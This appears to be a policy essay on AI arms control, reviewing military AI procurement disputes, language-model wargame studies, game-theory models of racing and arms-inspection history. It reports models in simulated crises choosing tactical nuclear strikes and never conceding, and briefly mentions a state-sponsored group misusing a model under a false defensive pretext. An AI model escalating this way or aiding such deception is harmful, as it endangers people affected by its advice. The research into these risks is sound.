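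The companies have become more willing to do military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract expire and ruled out work on weapons. Newsmax reports that Google has since removed those restrictions. Its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the Pentagon announced the portal in December 2025, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined in August 2026.

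Claude did not join, because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US government usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, argued that soldiers would get ineffective weapons because Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into the model, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Claude was by then deeply embedded in classified networks, and the Pentagon allowed six months to switch to other suppliers.

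The courts have split over the dispute. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Defense News reported. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

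The Pentagon had already shown the same concern when it asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request, according to records that Biddle (2026) described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

The Pentagon objected to letting a private company decide how it could fight, so the dispute does not show that the government would reject limits agreed with a rival. The government would negotiate a treaty's limits itself, in return for equal limits on China. The dispute is better evidence about corporate safeguards, because a company can refuse to supply a use but cannot prevent it while its competitors are willing to sell.

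Chinese agencies can obtain models in other ways. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military unit can run one on its own computers without a contract or the developer's consent. The espionage campaign shows that a state-sponsored group could also use an American model by claiming to do defensive security work. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that customers in China still reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI closed its own service to the country. Those customers were building commercial products, but a military buyer could use the same route.

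### Language models in wargames

A government that consults a language model in a crisis risks getting advice that favours escalation. Researchers have studied this risk by having models play national leaders in simulated conflicts.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) began the debate with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which is now mainly of historical interest. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

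Simple precautions can reduce the tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut average escalation scores by 48 per cent. In a separate test, adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut scores by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict military use of language models were premature. However, they tested only one model, and even with these changes the simulated nations became more hostile over the two weeks.

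Newer models were no more peaceful in a harder game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises over 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first, and each could announce one action and take another.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

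All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game, which sometimes simulated accidents, replaced its move with a more violent one. Both times GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, so an accident was unlikely to be harmless.

The most recent and by far the largest study found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models for advice in 151 situations written by experts. Half concerned escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

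In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended use less than 2 per cent of the time. The most and least escalatory models, GLM and ERNIE, were both Chinese, so the results did not divide by the models' country of origin. The country receiving the advice mattered more, with an average rate across the models of 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

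The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The large difference in nuclear use between this study and Payne's probably comes from their designs as well as the models. Jensen and colleagues asked for one piece of advice at a time, while Payne let two players provoke each other over many turns and declared a winner. If so, part of the danger arises from the exchange between two systems, and researchers would miss it by questioning one alone. Neither study gave people the same choices, so neither shows that a model would do worse than a human leader. Jensen and colleagues do cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models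 could respond more aggressively than national security experts.

### From military value to refusal

Dodge and Hochberg infer from AI's military value that states will undermine any agreement that effectively restricts them. They ask why adversaries would want meaningful regulation when a model can produce offensive cyber capability on an industrial scale. The inference would be stronger if AI reliably benefited the state that used it. The evidence from Iran, the espionage campaign and the wargames shows that AI systems do a great deal of work quickly but also make errors, and that even when they succeed at a task, their owners may not get the result they wanted.

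A state can deal with some of the problems of unreliable AI on its own by testing a model before using it, writing better instructions, and keeping a person in charge of important decisions. None of this requires a treaty, so the unreliability of a state's own systems is only a modest argument for cooperation.

Each government has some interest in the reliability of its rival's AI. If Chinese commanders acted on a model's bad advice in a crisis over Taiwan, American forces would suffer however carefully the Pentagon had tested its own software. Fujimoto and Benz see a parallel with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow used arms control to limit weapons that made both sides less secure. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

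This shared interest supports rules on how armed forces use AI more than a limit on developing it. A government could even argue that it should build better models faster because they will be more reliable, but the evidence that they will be is weak so far. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in simulations.

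Governments must also recognise the danger before it can lead them to cooperate. In its disputes with suppliers, the Pentagon has worried much more about models that refuse orders than about models that go too far. It would have little reason to negotiate over safeguards it regards as a military weakness. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said humans will keep control of decisions to use them, though Jensen and colleagues point out that a model could still shape the advice those humans receive.

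## Whether rivalry makes racing the best choice

The value of AI explains why a state would want more of it, but the case against agreement also depends on the claim that a state does best to race even when both sides would gain by holding back together. Koonin bases this claim on self-interest, arguing that countries keep their commitments only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

Koonin's main example is climate policy. Governments made agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris but achieved far less than they had promised. Some countries withdrew, some quietly revised their targets, and some reported compliance while their emissions kept rising. Koonin attributes this to incentives rather than to insincere negotiators. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. He expects a limit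 on AI to be harder to keep, because a state that complied while its rival did not would lose security as well as income. He also expects the limit to bind open societies more tightly, because outsiders could see whether they were complying, while a secretive authoritarian state could hide its violations.

The comparison with climate only partly fits. A country that keeps burning coal suffers a small share of the damage it does, whereas a country that lost control of a very powerful AI system would be among the first victims. Koonin's rule also accounts for the burden of complying but not the harm from racing. If racing carries a serious chance of disaster, restraint may be the better choice. A simple game-theory model shows how high that chance would have to be.

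### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one unit in both cases, so both states race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. A promise to hold back would not help, since each state would gain by breaking it.

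Rivalry deepens the dilemma. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe what a state wants from AI with a short formula:

utility = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

In the model, ψ (psi) stands for how much a state minds its rival's progress. Competing states in the model put less effort into alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, than would be best for the world, because safety work takes resources away from building capability and the rival also benefits from the added safety.

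Under the same formula, with the payoffs above and ψ at 0, a state gains 1 by breaking mutual restraint, and mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each state than mutual racing. When ψ is 0.5, the gain from breaking restraint rises to 2.5, and the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual racing falls to 1. When ψ is 1, a state gains 4 by breaking restraint, and mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing, so two states that care only about relative gains have nothing to negotiate over.

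### Adding a shared catastrophe

So far the only drawback to racing has been the rival's response. Suppose racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of control over an AI system, that lowers each state's payoff by 20 regardless of who caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. In the last column of the table, p is 10 per cent and q is 12 per cent.

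| The state | Its rival | Payoff to the state without catastrophe | Expected payoff with catastrophe | With p = 10%, q = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| races | restrains | 4 | 4 − 20p | 2 |
| restrains | races | 0 | −20p | −2 |
| races | races | 1 | 1 − 20q | −1.4 |

If the rival shows restraint, restraint is better when 3 > 4 − 20p, which means the risk from a single racer, p, must exceed 5 per cent. If the rival races, racing is still better when 20(q − p) < 1, which means the second racer must add less than five percentage points to the risk.

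At 10 and 12 per cent both conditions hold, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Holding back gains the state 1 if the rival also holds back (3 instead of 2) and loses it 0.6 if the rival races (−2 instead of −1.4). If x is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when x is greater than 0.6 × (1 − x), which means x must be greater than 0.375. A state could therefore do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

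The 37.5 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumptions. With risks of 6 and 8 per cent, a state would need to be 75 per cent confident that its rival would show restraint, but with risks of 20 and 22 per cent, it would need to be only 17 per cent confident. Fear of falling behind raises the required confidence. If the payoff for restraining alone were −5 instead of 0, before counting the catastrophe, the figure would rise from 37.5 to about 85 per cent. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium, but the two states would need much better evidence about each other to reach it.

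Intense rivalry also makes restraint harder to sustain. If ψ is 1 and the catastrophe still lowers each state's payoff by 20, a state does better to match its rival's restraint only when the risk of catastrophe from one state racing exceeds 20 per cent.

A state does best by restraining, whatever its rival does, when p is above 5 per cent and a second racer adds more than five percentage points to the risk. With p at 10 per cent and q at 16, a state facing a racing rival gets −2 by restraining and −2.2 by racing, so it would hold back even without a treaty. A very high risk alone does not produce this result. If one racer made catastrophe 90 per cent likely and a second raised that to 92, the second state would still gain slightly by racing, because most of the danger would exist anyway. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on whether a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely,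 for example by pushing both states to skip safety tests.

If racing is fairly safe when one state does it but dangerous when both do, with risks of, say, 3 and 10 per cent, each state wants to race alone but would give way to a rival that was certain to race. This is the game of chicken, and it favours the state that first convinces the other it will not stop.

### What the formal models assume and find

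Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous if these assumptions hold. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. Capabilities would have to improve so fast to outrun every other military that there would be little time to learn how to control them. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own country's institutions.

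They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival has a better than one in nine chance of doing the same. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore support an agreement. But the figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the large gap between 10 and 2. Leaders who expected to control the system themselves might not see the concentration of power as a drawback.

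Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in states' own interest. In their model, a state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is slower but completely safe. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two states, the advantage of winning over losing, the uncertainty of the technology, and the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

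If two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize and uncertainty is low, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Between those thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to match the other's choice. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up is then less likely to decide who wins. If the states are unequally capable, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, which is the outcome American opponents of a pause fear.

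In the model, a moratorium is more attractive than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely. States might find it harder to accept an indefinite halt, in which nobody gets the benefits.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, so a moratorium may be nearer than people assume. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. They also cite opinion polls and open letters, which show what the public and researchers fear but not what leaders would do. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

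Two studies from the research organisation RAND find that greater dangers from AI can favour cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still accelerate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses a series of games and finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

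In these models, racing can be the best choice for a state that values victory highly and thinks the shared danger is small, but none of them shows that rivalry alone makes it so. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks the same way, which leaves out much of the real disagreement.

### If the danger is small or the winner can control it

People who favour racing can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers used in it. If the risk from one racer is 1 per cent, racing alone yields 3.8 in the game above and restraint yields 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of this view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash thinks an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

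The post's author, who teaches philosophy, replies with a formula. Let W be how good winning would be and D how bad doom would be, both measured from zero, the value of a world where nobody builds superintelligence. A state whose rival is holding back should also hold back if the probability of doom is greater than W / (W + D). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, but fear of losing raises the confidence each state needs that the other will hold back.

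A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that, to someone who hoped to shape the whole future by their own values, winning might be at least as good as doom would be bad. The reader added that an individual leader might hope superintelligence would let them live vastly longer. A leader who thought this way could rationally accept a risk that would appal most citizens.

Racing can also make sense to a state that takes the danger seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10 is less than 20. An agreement could reverse that decision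 by bringing the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make the world safer. A country with a comfortable lead, he suggested, could use part of that lead to work on alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan takes for granted that China would refrain from a preventive war, that the United States could intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that American leaders would treat safety as an important goal.

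The plan also has a problem if the rival believes the same thing about itself. Suppose each state puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent if it races alone, but at 15 per cent if its rival does. Both agree that the risk is 12 per cent if they both race. Each expects 3.4 from racing alone, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, each expects −1.4 from racing too and −3 from restraint. So both race and end up with −1.4, because each was confident in its own safety.

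Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of starting a race, without modeling them formally. The country that starts it may be overtaken, may provoke a war, or may help bring about an AI that nobody controls. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third matters most to whether racing is the best choice, because it alone makes winning the race as dangerous as losing it.

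The case for racing depends heavily on beliefs about that danger, and Rendall and colleagues disagree with Fearon about it. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, just as people could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair reason not to set the risk at zero, but it does not help to establish whether the risk is nearer to 1 per cent or 20.

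Experts do not agree on the number either. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, the point at which the simple game above changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. In the surveys behind their 15 per cent figure, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Among company leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the figure is not zero. Two officials who agree on every step of the reasoning could therefore give opposite advice if one believes a lower estimate than the other.

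A higher estimate of the risk does not always make leaders cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think defeat is as bad as extinction may accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid defeat.

### Whether the rival is racing

In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, identifies the expectation that the rival will race as one of the assumptions that the case for racing requires. If China has no plan to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent reason to do so either. The case also assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without one, the loser could catch up later, and losing would be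 much less serious.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

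There is some evidence that China may be racing. The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but a cautious American official could hardly ignore it. A government can also conceal its intentions. Public statements and budgets may be enough if a state needs only 17 per cent confidence that its rival is not racing, but probably not if it needs 85 per cent.

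Mistaken beliefs could also become self-fulfilling. If Washington races because it expects Beijing to, Beijing will have good reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race in this way, and they recommend that it work on AI safety both alone and with other countries.

### When the game is repeated

States decide repeatedly whether to race, and they can watch each other and respond. This can support restraint even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the game continues for many rounds, and each state restrains itself until it sees the other race, then races for ever. A state that races first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while continued restraint brings 3 each round. Restraint is the better choice if a state values each round at least one-third as much as the one before.

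Slow detection weakens this threat. A state that values each round at 90 per cent of the one before gains nothing by cheating if its rival notices within ten rounds. At 70 per cent, the rival must notice within three. These limits hold only if there will be later rounds. If a few months of secret racing could win the contest for good, the threat of future punishment would not deter cheating.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a more realistic model in which two AI companies can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between zero and the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers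 its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain restraint in equilibrium, and they race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, mutual racing and joint pacing, in which both advance only as fast as safety research, are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, joint pacing remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing does not.

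When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies that keep pace with fast safety research give up little growth, so a smaller danger is enough to hold them back. A government could therefore make mutual restraint easier to sustain by funding safety research, even without its rival's agreement.

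In the model, however, pacing requires a company that is ahead to wait while the other catches up, which Washington would find hard to accept. If capabilities have moved too far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much during a long pause and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout. Delay could therefore rule out an agreement that was once possible.

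Hidden progress makes restraint even harder. A company that secretly races for a time L builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep pacing only if L is short, but at high levels they do so however long L is, because racing is too dangerous even when undetected.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States would weigh a disaster's other harms as well as lost profits, which should make restraint easier. But the companies in the model know exactly where the safe limit lies, while governments have no agreed way to measure it.

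In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists asked what happens when stopping is irreversible and each company suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. When trust is high, the chance that two rational companies race forever shrinks with the square of the odds each assigns to the other being rational. Very noisy monitoring can also keep both companies racing, because news that one has stopped arrives too late for the other to follow.

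The two papers together suggest that monitoring exposes cheating and lets a state prove that it is holding back. A state will weigh both benefits against what inspectors might learn about its defences.

### More than two players

Adding players usually makes restraint harder. In the stag hunt above, a state needed to be 37.5 per cent confident that its one rival would hold back. Suppose instead that it has five rivals that decide independently, and that even one of them racing would do as much harm as the single rival racing did. The state must then be 37.5 per cent confident that all five will hold back, so it needs to be about 82 per cent confident in each.

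The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone, because even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the one with the lowest estimate of the risk is the most likely to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes had no realistic prospect of building a frontier model. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by pointing out that the necessary computing power and talent are highly concentrated, though they think more states may acquire the capacity later.

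Companies within each country are players too. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. The executives' support is evidence that some of the people closest to the race do not see it as a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to keep racing whatever the others did. It is weaker evidence that they would stop, because a company can endorse a joint slowdown and still keep racing while it waits for its rivals to begin.

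## Why inspection can threaten the state inspected

A state that admits inspectors can prove it is keeping an agreement, but the inspectors may also learn how to attack or overtake it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever the rival wanted. In their theory, states refuse such access because it could also make them less secure.

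### The two requirements of a deal

In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period, the watching state either starts a conflict or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. If the other state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to arm in secret. "Conflict" covers any costly response, from war or sabotage to an arms race.

Whether a deal can hold without inspections depends on seven quantities:

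- δ (delta) is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's attempt succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt in that period.
- W is what the arming state would get from a conflict once it had armed.
- V is what it gets if the deal collapses before it has armed.
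- S is the surplus, the value the two states save between them by keeping the deal.

The arming state can be persuaded to comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a state loses it by cheating. A cheating state loses the reward if it succeeds, since everyone then knows it has armed, or if it fails and is caught. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement, because it sets a minimum for τ.

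Satellites and spies may be enough to meet that minimum. If they are not, the arming state has to admit inspectors, and the deal must also meet a security requirement:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the watching state would get from a conflict after its inspectors had been at work. The left-hand side adds what the watching state could get by attacking using what it had learned, what its rival could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, and 1 for the current period, which the states have already divided. The right-hand side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

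Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, so that inspections did not raise M, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would without a deal. It would lose nothing by signing, and both states would save the cost of arming.

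### A worked example

Suppose the dispute is worth 1 per period and δ is 0.95, so that its total value is 20. A conflict would give the watching state 12 and the arming state 6, but the arming state would get 14 if it had already armed. Trying to arm costs 0.2 per period. The watching state would rather start a conflict than let its rival keep trying to arm. A deal therefore saves the 2 that conflict would destroy, and S is 2.

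If λ is 0.1, the temptation to cheat is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.56, and the expected punishment is 0.19 + 1.71τ. A deal without inspections therefore needs a detection rate of about 22 per cent per period. If λ is 0.2, the temptation rises to 1.32 and the required detection rate to about 62 per cent.

Faster arming also makes inspections harder to accept. When λ is 0.1, inspections can raise the watching state's conflict payoff from 12 to about 13.4 before the deal fails, but only to about 12.6 when λ is 0.2. A state that could arm quickly has a better alternative to the deal, so the deal leaves less value to discourage its rival from exploiting what the inspectors find.

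Inspections must detect enough to satisfy the watching state without revealing too much about the arming state, and sometimes no inspection system can do both. Suppose satellites and spies alone detect 10 per cent of attempts to arm, and each ten percentage points that inspections add shifts 0.2 of the conflict payoff from the arming state to the watching state. If λ is 0.1, any detection rate between about 23 and 80 per cent supports a deal. If λ is 0.2, no deal is possible, because the watching state needs a detection rate of at least 79 per cent and any rate above about 40 per cent reveals too much.

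The proof that a deal is always possible when there is no trade-off assumes that a state can achieve little in the one period before its rival reacts. In this example, even certain detection cannot deter cheating once λ exceeds about 0.28. The assumption is reasonable for warships, which take years to build, but it would fit AI poorly if a few months of secret work could produce a lasting lead.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect. The results are similar, but the trade-off now has to be mild enough for both states, so one with too much to hide can prevent an agreement that the other would accept.

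### Iraq and the interwar navies

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a trade-off that prevented a deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work from American intelligence, so only very intrusive inspections could provide that proof. Inspectors most needed to see the same sites that kept Saddam Hussein safe. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security.

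The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at palaces and security sites, and American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime contributed to the 2003 war.

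The second case is the arms talks between the two world wars. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Neither naval treaty included inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one through its ordinary sources. Air forces and armies were different because a factory making commercial planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

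Inspections could have solved this problem, as they had in Germany after the First World War. France wanted them, but Britain refused, largely because it was afraid of showing how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing this if they saw how low British stocks had fallen. So the information a state most wants to hide may be evidence of its own weakness, and it may want to hide this from a friendly state.

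### The Cold War

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from the start. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA expected the United States to learn more in general, because Soviet society was so closed, but expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from inspections of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was poor.

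The United States may now be in a similar position with AI. Its society is more open than China's, so Chinese inspectors would learn less about its politics and economy that is not already public. But American developers are ahead, so learning how they train their best models would be valuable to China.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. In 1972 the two countries signed a similar agreement, SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. It limited missile silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites could count silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better satellites, which removed the need for inspections.

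Vaynman and Volpe explain the same change differently. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans could see the rockets but could not tell what they were for. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart in a 1971 estimate, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that this had little to do with better satellites. Both explanations may be partly right. The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, since it would have been left with fewer weapons than the United States.

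The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, included inspections. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night, so satellites could not track them. The United States at first called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. By 1987 US officials had realised what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, and the CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether.

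The solution was for each side to watch the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor that measured the second stage without opening the canister, so inspectors could identify a banned missile while learning little about the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations. Both governments accepted this because the risk was tolerable and the inspections were much safer than the original proposal.

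Soviet leaders had also come to think that inspections would reveal waste and disorder that their generals were hiding, more than military secrets. It is hard to know how much this change of mind led to the treaty, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States and had reason to welcome a low estimate of the risk. But if a government's view of the danger can change this much in a few years, how severe the trade-off is depends partly on judgement, and a refusal to admit inspectors may not be permanent.

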